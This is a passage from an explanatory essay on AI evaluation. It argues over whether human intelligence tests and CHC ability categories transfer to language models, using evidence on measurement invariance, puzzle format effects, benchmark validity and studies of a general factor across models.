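Invariance fails here, mainly in the bottom row. If half of each group has strong working memory, a person who passes has a 90% chance of being in the strong half (0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.10)), but a model that passes has only a 54% chance (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). Also, 87.5% of the models would pass, compared with 50% of the people, although the two groups are equally able. A test can also underestimate a model's ability. A model that reasons well but can't make out a picture will fail puzzles that an equally good human reasoner would solve.

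Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked for invariance in real data, using a personality questionnaire. One item, which asks people whether they are inventive, is supposed to measure open-mindedness. Among 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait. The researchers also gave the questionnaire to GPT-4 a hundred times and got a loading of 0.25. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, which was 36% for the people and about 6% for the model.

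The example is limited because it concerns personality and because a hundred runs of one model are not much like a hundred people, as Sühr and colleagues acknowledge. But the ten abilities would need this kind of check, and Hendrycks and colleagues scored only two models, which is far too few to run one.

### The case against human tests

GPT-4 reportedly scored above 100 on an IQ test in 2023, where 100 is by design the human average. Hendrycks and colleagues evidently don't think GPT-4 was AGI, and they gave it 27% overall and zero for on-the-spot reasoning, which is a large part of what IQ tests measure. If a test showed the same ability in a machine as in a person, GPT-4 would have had at least average human intelligence, and many people would have to say that AGI arrived that year.

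The battery covers more ground than an IQ test, and "well-educated" sets a higher bar than average. These differences explain GPT-4's low total on the battery, but not how a system with no measurable reasoning did well on an IQ test full of reasoning problems. Either one of the tests measured GPT-4's reasoning incorrectly or the two measured different things, and in both cases a human test score can't be taken at face value.

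Sühr and colleagues argue that a psychological test is an instrument calibrated on a particular population, so researchers who use it on a new kind of subject have to validate it again. They compare using a human test on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a zero would not mean that the robot had died. They want tests built for AI instead, based on how models actually differ from one another.

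Researchers who build such tests would have a big advantage over psychologists. They can change a model's training data or the wording of a question, then run the test again on a subject with no memory of the first attempt. Sühr and colleagues propose a programme for developing these tests, but the tests don't exist yet. They list basic open questions, including whether a model should count as an individual or a population, and what would count as a representative sample of models. One public leaderboard had about 4,500 models on it, many of them adapted from the same few. Psychologists needed decades to establish that working memory is distinct from short-term memory, and AI researchers would have to do similar work on models that are replaced every few months.

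CHC theory is also limited because it describes how people differ from one another. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden argued in 2003 that a statistical model of differences between people does not show what happens inside any one of them. For example, fast typists may well make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist will make more mistakes by speeding up. Someone who knew only the correlation across the group would wrongly expect a typist who sped up to make fewer mistakes.

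Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest components, and they call several components of current AI defective. Correlations between people's scores can't establish that the ten abilities are components of anything, though other evidence might. For example, Henry Molaison's selective loss of memory is a good reason to think that memory storage is a separate component of the human brain. But that neurological evidence doesn't carry over to a transformer.

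Factor analysis can't detect abilities that everyone has to the same degree, so CHC theory may omit abilities that a machine lacks. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, from early 2025, gives some candidates: working out what the problem is, deciding what to do first and recognising when to give up.

Some psychologists doubt CHC theory even as an account of people. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued in 2019 that in many test batteries the general factor accounts for most of the reliable variation, and the broad abilities add little. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to that article without discussing it. If Canivez and Youngstrom are right, the ten domains are a reasonable checklist of things to test, but there is less reason to treat the ten scores as measuring ten separate abilities.

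### The same puzzle as text and as a picture

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles similar to Chollet's ARC but easier. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, such as the removal of the top and bottom objects. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers gave the models each puzzle in two forms, as a picture and as rows of digits with one digit for each colour, and compared the results with those of people who had seen the pictures.

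| Solver | Digits | Pictures | Pictures, with Python tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | not tested | 73.0% | not tested |

A grader would conclude that o3 reasons slightly better than people do if the test used only digits, but that it can barely reason at all if the test used only pictures. Both versions had the same rules, so o3's ability to reason about them can't explain a gap of more than 70 points. The percentages come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to what current ones can do, but they show how much a test's format can matter.

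Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state each puzzle's rule in words. With pictures and Python tools, o3 stated the rule the designers intended on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. So the models often understood puzzles they got wrong, and their low scores on pictures underestimated their reasoning.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) had already found the same pattern on ConceptARC, where the version of GPT-4 that accepted images did substantially worse than the text-only one. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (2025) reports that models shown a picture of a 20-by-20 grid often confuse a cell with its neighbours. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) separates perception from reasoning on puzzles of this type and attributes most of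 the gap between models and people to perception.

The size of the gap depends a good deal on the material. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that models lost 7.2 points on average when they received the same mathematics problems as images instead of text. A picture of a written problem is presumably easier to read than a coloured grid. The gap persisted in larger and more recent models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash.

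Presenting a visual puzzle as text keeps a machine's poor eyesight from hiding good reasoning, but it can also make the puzzle easier in ways unrelated to eyesight. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (2026) argues that putting a visual matrix into words already solves part of the problem, because someone has decided which features to mention. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) notes that text versions usually assume perfect perception, so it adds simulated uncertainty about what is in the picture.

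People may find matrix puzzles harder in text than in pictures. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026), nine people solved only about 44% of matrix puzzles made of letters and symbols. An earlier study had put human accuracy on picture matrices at 81%. The exact difference means little, because the puzzles were different and only nine people took the text version. Still, the ten models in the 2026 study did better on text than on pictures, so switching from pictures to text seems to help models and hurt people.

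The same researchers ran a working-memory test in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries to avoid pointless repeat searches. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their earlier moves. The models always had the full record, but several scored close to zero on the hard version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description that contained no information beyond what was in the picture. Calling both results "working memory" hides the fact that people mainly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information they had been given.

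### Enlarged grids

Perception can also cause errors when a puzzle is presented as text. In December 2024, the blogger anokas tested this in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* by taking 39 ARC puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved and duplicating every row and column. This quadrupled the number of cells in each grid but left the logic of the puzzles unchanged. The model then solved only 8 of the 39.

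Chance could explain some of the failures, because o1-mini doesn't give the same answer every time. Of 57 puzzles it had solved before, it solved 39 again, or about two thirds. At that rate it should have solved at least 26 of the 39 enlarged puzzles. It solved 8, which is far too few for chance to explain.

Grid size made no clear difference to how hard people found a puzzle. This suggests that ARC measured both how well the models of 2024 could find a rule and how long a string of digits they could handle. Scores would then jump when a new model could handle longer strings, and anokas thinks this may have exaggerated o3's improvement in reasoning. The argument is plausible, but anokas had no access to o3 and couldn't test it on the enlarged puzzles.

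### Reworded questions and wrong reasons

A model can also get the right answer with a rule that fails on other versions of the puzzle. In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, put their code numbers in order and return the colour with the second smallest. This happened to give the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary, and the rule would fail if the middle colour had the highest number.

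Beger and colleagues classified the rules behind o3's correct answers to the text puzzles and found that about 27% were either wrong or based on something the designers hadn't intended. The figure for people was about 7%. The comparison is rough, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the human rules. Also, no one has checked whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had to work with digits. Even so, o3's score of 77% on the text puzzles overstated how often it had grasped the idea a puzzle was designed to test.

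Changing the surface details of a question is an easier way to find such problems. GSM-Symbolic, which Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024, is a set of school mathematics problems with different names and numbers but the same structure. Models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed. In another version, the researchers added an irrelevant remark that a pupil who understood the problem would mostly ignore, such as that some of the kiwis in a basket were smaller than average. Accuracy then fell by as much as 65%.

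A typical analogy puzzle is "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" In a 2023 study, GPT-3 matched people on puzzles like this. Other researchers then altered the puzzles, for example by reordering the alphabet, and found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse while people did not. GPT-3's original score seems to have depended partly on how often the ordinary alphabet appears in training text. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) recommends building such changes into the test and reporting results across them, since a single average can hide the failures.

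Memorisation is a common explanation for results like these, but not the only one. A model might have seen the exact question, or many similar ones, or it might have a method that works only on familiar material. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers of the original ARC made every puzzle unique to rule out memorisation. The results with enlarged grids and colour codes show that unique puzzles don't rule out the other two possibilities.

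A high score can also reflect the programmer's intelligence rather than the machine's. François Chollet pointed out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that the tasks in human intelligence tests are publicly known, so a programmer can solve the general form of a task and write the solution into the software. The 1960s program ANALOGY was built this way. Modern developers write few such solutions by hand, but training a model on thousands of generated matrix puzzles could have much the same effect.

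### How well validated AI benchmarks are

Graders who want to avoid human tests could use AI researchers' benchmarks. Hendrycks and colleagues already use some for particular tasks. But most benchmarks are less well validated than the human tests they would replace.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More than a quarter relied at least partly on whatever questions were easy to obtain, which can bias a test in ways that are easy to miss. For instance, an exam that forbids calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how well the model handles harder arithmetic.

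Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two reasoning tests should agree more closely with each other than with a knowledge test. But capability benchmarks with different labels often agreed as closely as those with the same label, which also bears on whether models have a general factor of ability. BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

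The answer format sometimes mattered more than the subject. Haznitrama and colleagues found that, on the same text matrices, GPT-5 scored 54.0% when it chose from eight options and 60.5% when it wrote its own answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 56.0% to 38.5%. The format therefore determined which model scored higher, and neither format is obviously the correct one.

### Whether the scores predict anything else

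The scores could still be useful if they predict how a system will do on other tasks, but the evidence that human tests do this for machines is thin. Haznitrama and colleagues found that their combined score, from matrices, the box search and card sorting, correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 ordinary benchmarks. But the individual tests didn't always predict what they should have. Card sorting, which measures how well a person adapts to a new rule, correlated at only 0.24 with a test of how well models switch between tasks, which is indistinguishable from zero with ten models. Picture matrices did better, correlating at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2, although only six models had scores on both.

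Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, designed a method to predict whether an AI system will answer a question correctly. They wrote 18 scales, each with a rubric for rating how much of some ability or knowledge a question requires, and had a language model apply them to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A system's ability on a scale depends on how demanding the questions can get before the system starts to fail. In one illustration, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales. The system should fail, because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the question requires 4.

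Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than black-box statistical methods did, especially on tasks and benchmarks the predictor had not seen before. An average score, such as their example of DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics competition, can't predict which questions a model will get wrong.

Zhou and colleagues' method is good evidence that ability scores can be predictive, but it doesn't validate the AGI Score, which covers different abilities. They started from a list that drew on human psychology, animal cognition and AI research. They regard working memory and processing speed as "not very insightful for AI systems", but those two abilities account for 20 of the 100 points in the AGI Score.

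The questions in their study also came from benchmarks, and real work is a harder test. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of the benchmarks they reviewed used complete real-world tasks. David Rein of Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit, told Science News that companies' benchmark results "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world", though they can be useful for comparing models. He said this in early 2025, and models have since become far more useful at work. But to find out how much the AGI Score adds, researchers would have to score many systems on the ten abilities and compare those scores with how well the systems do actual jobs.

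### The defence of human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues expect some of these problems. They prefer narrow tasks to broad ones, so that a system can't use a strength in one area to make up for a weakness in another. They also advise rewording questions. GSM-Symbolic and the altered alphabets support this advice, because the reworded questions exposed weaknesses that the originals had not.

New questions, however, don't restore measurement invariance. A model can look back at a new list of digits as easily as a famous one, and it finds a new picture as hard to read as an old one. Graders can deal with this better by testing the same ability in several forms. The AGI Score already does this for working memory, where GPT-5 got 2 out of 2 points for text, 0 out of 2 for sound and 1 out of 4 for images. Anyone who saw only the text result would think GPT-5 had no problem with working memory.

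The other defence of CHC theory is that there is no better alternative. Human beings are the only agreed example of general intelligence, and no other account of its parts has been tested for a century. Zhou and colleagues drew up a different list of abilities that gives useful predictions, but it also borrows from human psychology, and it leaves out hearing because hearing wasn't relevant to language models. CHC theory is a sensible place to start when deciding what to test, and using it makes it harder to leave out whatever current models are bad at. But graders need studies of machines to know what a pass means when a machine takes the test, and for most of the ten domains nobody has done them yet.

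## Testing whether models have a general factor

The AGI Score counts abilities, but when psychologists speak of general intelligence, they usually mean the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on the others. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter published their formula, mentions theorists who define intelligence as the factor behind this tendency.

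A general factor is inferred from correlations across a group of systems, so a count that describes one system can't show whether the group has one. If a hundred systems all scored 100%, a psychologist would find no general factor among them, because there would be no differences to correlate. A hundred systems scoring between 5% and 15% might have a very strong general factor.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the complexity researcher Krakauer (2026) was surprised that AI researchers had debated general intelligence with so little reference to what psychologists mean by it. He and several others have looked for a general factor in the scores of AI models. A strong general factor would make adding up ability scores look less arbitrary, since all the scores would partly reflect the same thing.

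### From correlations to a first component

The correlations below are a small part of a table in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) and are based on the scores of 591 models. The three tests are school arithmetic problems, exam questions about passages on European history, and sentences with a missing word.

| | Arithmetic | History | Sentences |
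|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| History | 0.68 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Sentences | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1 |

Principal component analysis looks for the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model. The analyst first rescales each test so that its scores have a variance of 1, and requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1, since otherwise larger weights would always win. Here the best weights are about 0.55 for arithmetic and 0.59 for each of the other two. The variance of the weighted sum is then:

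1 + 2 × (0.55 × 0.59 × 0.68 + 0.55 × 0.59 × 0.69 + 0.59 × 0.59 × 0.86) ≈ 2.49

This weighted sum is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue, λ₁. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The other two eigenvalues in this example are 0.37 and 0.14. The eigenvalues of a correlation table always add up to the number of tests, which makes it easy to calculate two summary figures:

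share of variance = λ₁ ÷ Σλ = 2.49 ÷ 3 = 83%

effective dimensionality = (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ² = 3² ÷ (2.49² + 0.37² + 0.14²) = 1.4

If the tests were unrelated, each eigenvalue would be 1, the first component would explain a third of the variance, and the effective dimensionality would be 3. If the tests ranked and spaced the models identically, the first component would explain all of the variance and the effective dimensionality would be 1. An effective dimensionality of 1.4 means the models differ mostly along one dimension, from worse to better, and a little in other ways.

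The share of variance attributed to a general factor depends on the number of tests and the method. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the first principal component explains 62.5% of the variance with four tests but 54% with twelve. A principal component also includes some random error and some variance specific to each test, whereas factor analysis is designed to explain only what the tests have in common. A general factor therefore usually explains a smaller share than the first principal component of the same data.

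### Twelve tests and 591 models

In a 2024 study in the journal *Intelligence*, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the public Hugging Face repository. They removed 85% of the models because many were copies or slight variations of others, which would have inflated the correlations between test scores. They picked 12 tests to represent four of the broad abilities in CHC theory: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge.

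All 66 correlations were positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. The general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. Some of the difference probably comes from the tests. Models can answer thousands of questions without fatigue, which makes their scores very reliable, and the average correlation fell to 0.63 among the six shortest tests. The battery was also narrow, with no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed.

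Ilić and Gignac did not find the four broad abilities. The structure they had planned to test produced impossible results (negative variances), and they ended up with the general factor and one narrower factor that combined reading with specialised knowledge. This is a problem for the AGI Score, whose ten domains are based on the same kind of broad abilities. But the tests were ordinary AI benchmarks that Ilić and Gignac had sorted into CHC categories afterwards, and they describe their reasoning tests as "at best, acceptable".

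The researchers say it is unclear whether the factor represents intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skill acquired in training. They call it "artificial general ability" to avoid deciding. They do discuss the case for achievement, which is that developers train models on so much text that few test questions are new to them. Krakauer reports that they read the factor as achievement and not as intelligence, but this is more definite than what they wrote. The researchers also found that larger models tended to score higher on the factor, with diminishing returns.

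Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar factor in a later group of 156 models, where it accounted for 75% of the variance in scores on ten well-known benchmarks. They took this as evidence of a general capability, but also criticized the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing under different names.

### Krakauer's rise and fall

Krakauer wanted to know whether the factor changes as the technology does. He collected published scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Eight of the benchmarks had enough scores in common to compare. All 28 correlations between them were positive and averaged 0.82.

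His main analysis uses five benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Across the 19 models with scores on all five, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer compares this with Ilić and Gignac's 66%, but their figure is the share explained by a factor, not a component. The average correlation of 0.73 between their 12 tests implies that a first component would account for at least 75%, so the real gap is smaller than the difference between 90% and 66%.

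Much of the 90% reflects models improving over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 on almost everything, which by itself makes all the benchmarks correlate. Krakauer therefore fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. All ten correlations were still positive, and the first component still explained 77% of the variance. So models that scored well for their date on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

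He then split the models into four periods and repeated the analysis without GPQA Diamond, which left 22 models.

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer argues that in 2023 every laboratory was training bigger transformers on more data, so their models differed mainly in how far they had scaled. The laboratories then began to specialise, building models that reason at length before answering, models trained for code, and models that use tools. In his view, this is why the general factor rose in the first phase and fell in the second.

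The 64% in the last row of the table is not evidence that a general factor survived into the last period or that one disappeared. Krakauer checked his components with Horn's parallel analysis, which shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models thousands of times, so that any remaining correlation is accidental. It keeps a component only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of those from the shuffled data. He could not apply the test to the last period, which had only four models and four benchmarks. But in his shuffled data for seven models, the first component's share exceeded 64% about one time in 20, and it would do so more often with only four models.

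Krakauer's data are also incomplete, with scores for fewer than half of the model-benchmark pairs (he gives the coverage as 42%, though his count of 246 out of 546 comes to 45%). The gaps aren't random, because developers stop reporting old benchmarks as new ones appear. He acknowledges that the sample is small and calls many of the results provisional.

In a second analysis of the same four benchmarks, Krakauer started with the oldest models and added the rest one at a time in order of release, recalculating the first component at each step. Its share never fell below 90%. It peaked at 95.5% in early 2024 and ended at 93.3%. Krakauer says the early models dominate the pool and conceal the later decline. That is true, but the disagreement between the two analyses also suggests another explanation for the decline.

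Correlations between benchmark scores could fall even if laboratories had not specialised at all. Models released within a few months of each other are closer in ability than models released years apart, and correlations are weaker within a group of similar ability. For example, among several hundred decathletes ranging from beginners to Olympic champions, results in the ten events would correlate strongly because the champions would beat the beginners at everything. Among the Olympic finalists alone, the correlations would be much weaker, and a good thrower might well be a poor runner, even though the finalists are no worse as all-rounders than the beginners. By late 2024 the best models were also near the top of several of these benchmarks, which removed most of the remaining differences between their scores.

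Krakauer's best evidence for a real change is that the first component's share of the variance across all five benchmarks fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. The component passed Horn's test in both periods. The drop is suggestive, but each period had only seven models.

### The clusters beneath the factor

Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores of the 19 models and correlated what was left. MATH and GPQA Diamond were positively correlated (0.59), and he calls them a reasoning cluster. So were GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53), which he calls an execution cluster because both reward carrying out steps correctly. Pairs from different clusters were negatively correlated, with correlations as low as −0.80 for GSM8K and GPQA Diamond. MMLU belonged to neither cluster.

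Krakauer infers that models trade one skill for another after accounting for their general ability. But some of the negative correlations come from arithmetic. If a teacher subtracts each pupil's average mark from all of that pupil's marks, the remainders must add up to zero, so a pupil who scores above their own average in one subject must score below it in another. The five benchmarks had almost equal weights in Krakauer's first component, so subtracting it was much like subtracting each model's average score. With five tests, subtracting the average gives an average correlation of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25, even when there are no trade-offs, and Krakauer's average was −0.24.

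Which pairs stay positive is more informative, and by that measure the clusters were only partly stable. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third, while that between GSM8K and HumanEval fell only from 0.41 to 0.32. Horn's test did not support a second component in any period or in the whole sample, where the second eigenvalue was 0.35 and shuffled data often gave values above 1.

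Krakauer writes that the effective dimensionality on five benchmarks rose to 1.9 as reasoning models arrived, but the eigenvalues he reports for all 19 models give 1.23. He gives more importance to a change in the direction of the first component, but it turned by only 6.4 degrees, and the addition of a single model, DeepSeek V3, caused the turn.

### Larger and newer samples

Other researchers have since studied more models and agree with Krakauer that the first dimension is large. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a leaderboard on which one organisation tests every model the same way, which avoids the mixed sources in Krakauer's data. He had complete scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis again supported only one factor.

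Zhu also removed the effect of release date, which lowered the first factor's share of what the benchmarks had in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 points, so the true effect could be large or zero. Krakauer's 13-point drop, which was based on 19 models, must be at least as uncertain.

One factor was not quite enough to predict scores, though. Zhu hid four benchmarks based on paid work, one at a time, and predicted each one's scores from the other benchmarks. A simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation, and a set of three factors explained 81%. The gain was small but statistically clear, although the result reversed with a less accurate family of prediction methods.

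Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Scores were available for only 23% of the model-benchmark pairs. They hid some of these scores and predicted them best using two dimensions. All 133 benchmarks had positive weights on the first dimension. The second had long documents and coding at one end, and web research and competition mathematics at the other.

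Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, also found a second dimension, after a first component that explained about half the variance. Models at one end were good at office tasks and operating a computer but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The paper named the dimension "Claudiness" because the five models at the extreme were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. In all three analyses that looked closely at a second dimension, advanced mathematics is at one end and coding or computer work is at the other. Laboratories may well be specialising, as Krakauer says, though the effect is often too weak to distinguish from chance.

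Even a sample of thousands of models may be too small if many of them are near-copies. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed the answers of more than 4,000 models to individual questions from six benchmarks. They found a strong general factor, closely tied to model size, and weaker factors for particular benchmarks. But many of the models were adapted or merged versions of a few base models, and treating these as independent makes the factor structure look more certain than it is. When the models were ranked by the general factor, after allowing for such effects, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% remained in the top 1%. A strong general factor can therefore describe the models as a group well without reliably showing which is best.

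### When psychologists' tasks replace benchmarks

All these studies used AI benchmarks, most of which are long exams in mathematics, science, code or general knowledge. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead used tasks from psychology laboratories and found a smaller general factor. They gave 54 openly available models text versions of 13 tasks, such as repeating digits backwards, spotting when a letter matches the one two steps earlier, and working out what a character in a story wrongly believes. The first component explained only 39% of the variance, and 27% after they removed the effect of model size.

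Hou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory, social reasoning and metacognition (judging one's own answers). If these groups are real abilities in models, a model's score on one working-memory task should predict its other working-memory scores better than it predicts its scores in general. Using the groups improved predictions by 3%, which was within the range of chance, and about 15% of random groupings of the same sizes did at least as well. Two of the working-memory tasks, repeating digits and spotting repeated letters, correlated at only 0.08 in models, compared with 0.32 in people.

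These results are the most relevant to the AGI Score, because Hendrycks and colleagues use this kind of task and also score each group separately. They suggest that a model's working-memory score may depend heavily on which task the grader chooses. They don't show that models lack such abilities, because the models tested were mostly small and none was a leading closed model. The text versions of the tasks also removed time pressure and kept the material the models had to remember in view.

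| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% (factor) |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% (factor) |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% (component) |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 benchmarks | 79% (component) |
| Hou and colleagues | 54 | 13 psychological tasks | 39% (component) |

### Why scores can rise together without a common cause

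A general factor is a statistical regularity in test scores, and it may not correspond to a part of the mind or model that is used in every test. Charles Spearman, who discovered the human factor in 1904, thought of it as a kind of mental energy. Krakauer separates the regularity, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that a single capacity causes it. At least three theories accept the regularity but reject that cause.

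Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and each test uses 600 at random. Two tests will share about 360, and if all the elements matter equally, the scores will correlate at about 360/600, or 0.60. Every pair of tests will correlate like this, so factor analysis will produce a strong general factor, even though no element is more general than any other.

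Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, holds that some processes, such as controlling attention, are involved in very many tests, while others are involved only in verbal or only in spatial ones. A weakness in the widely used processes lowers a person's scores on almost all tests. In this theory, the general factor results from the overlap, and no single ability corresponds to it.

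Van der Maas's idea that abilities help one another develop is known as mutualism. *A complex network framework to model cognition* (2018) describes its mathematics, which comes from models of species that benefit one another. Each ability grows towards a limit, and the other abilities raise that limit. With two abilities, growth stops when:

x₁ = K₁ + m·x₂ and x₂ = K₂ + m·x₁

Here K₁ and K₂ are the levels the two abilities would each reach alone, and m is how strongly each ability helps the other. Suppose K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary from child to child by similar amounts. Solving the equations then gives a correlation of 2m/(1 + m²) between the final abilities. If m is 0.25, the correlation is 0.47, about the average for human tests, even though K₁ and K₂ are unrelated.

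Language models' scores on different tests can also rise together for reasons specific to how the models are developed. Most learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so a model trained on more or better text will know more about many subjects at once. Developers work on all the benchmarks they know their customers and rivals look at. Later models also benefit from better data, methods and hardware, whatever the test. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and warns that including models with a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up. Benchmarks in the same category correlated at 0.79 and those in different categories at 0.68, so the subject of a test made surprisingly little difference.

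In its analysis of Claudiness, Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers have the money to work on all of them. Claudiness is weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and didn't get outstanding mathematics as a by-product. Heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for the contingent world.

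A good test would be an unusual task that no developer had prepared for. In the deep world, the best general models should also be best at it. The laboratory tasks in CogBattery come closer to this than the standard benchmarks do, and their weaker factor is some evidence for the contingent world. The evidence isn't strong, because the models were different too and even in CogBattery the first component was closely related to model size.

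### What a general factor would lend to a checklist

A strong general factor would make the AGI Score's total more meaningful, because we could infer much about each part from it. Graders could also estimate abilities they hadn't tested. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict the rest of its published scores, with a typical error of about four points.

But a strong general factor would weaken the case for having ten domains. If one number nearly determined the rest, three or four well-chosen tests would be enough, and the cognitive profile would add little to the total score. A checklist is most useful when abilities vary separately. A single general score would hide results such as GPT-5's full marks in mathematics and zero in memory storage.

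A general factor also could not show how high the pass mark should be. Researchers have reported general factors in mice, dogs and orangutans, even though these animals lack the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult. Gignac and a colleague have proposed that AGI should refer to the pattern of correlations, whatever the level of ability. By that definition, fairly weak models could already have AGI, which is very far from what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by the term.

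We can't determine from the published AGI Scores whether the ten domains share a factor, because only two systems have been scored. Any domains whose scores differ between two systems correlate perfectly, so the first component necessarily accounts for 100% of the variance. Scoring more systems would fix this for most domains, but not for memory storage as long as every system scores zero. The benchmarks of Ilić and Gignac, Krakauer and Zhu include no tests of hearing or of memory that lasts from one session to the next, so a very strong general factor in their data is compatible with every model being very weak in those areas.

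A weak factor would do little to undermine the ten-ability definition, because a system can have all ten abilities whether or not they rise together in other systems. The two meanings of "general" can lead to different conclusions from the same data. Between Krakauer's second and third periods, average performance on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80%, while the first component's share fell from 92% to 77%. He concludes that AI is spreading out into a wider range of skills rather than heading towards AGI. Someone using a checklist of abilities would conclude that the same models had come closer to AGI.

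## Scoring a system: what is tested and what help it may use

Studies of a general factor start from existing scores, but an AGI Score has to be worked out by hand. For each narrow ability, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the kind of task a system should manage, give a few examples and often name a benchmark with a threshold. A grader gives the system such tasks, decides whether it has the ability and awards the points, usually one or two at a time.

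Some thresholds are sufficient, so a system that reaches one gets the points unless it has memorised the answers or fails on reworded questions. Others are only necessary, so the grader has to look further before awarding any points.

### Seven points for reasoning

On-the-spot reasoning is one of the better specified domains, with a number attached to every part.

| Ability | What the grader looks for | GPT-5 |
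|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions (sufficient) | 2 of 2 |
| Induction, in words | A high percentile among people on matrix puzzles | 2 of 2 |
| Induction, in pictures | The same, with the puzzles as images | 0 of 2 |
| Theory of mind | 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench (both necessary) | 2 of 2 |
| Planning | 90% on Natural Plan and on PlanBench's block-stacking problems (both necessary) | 1 of 1 |
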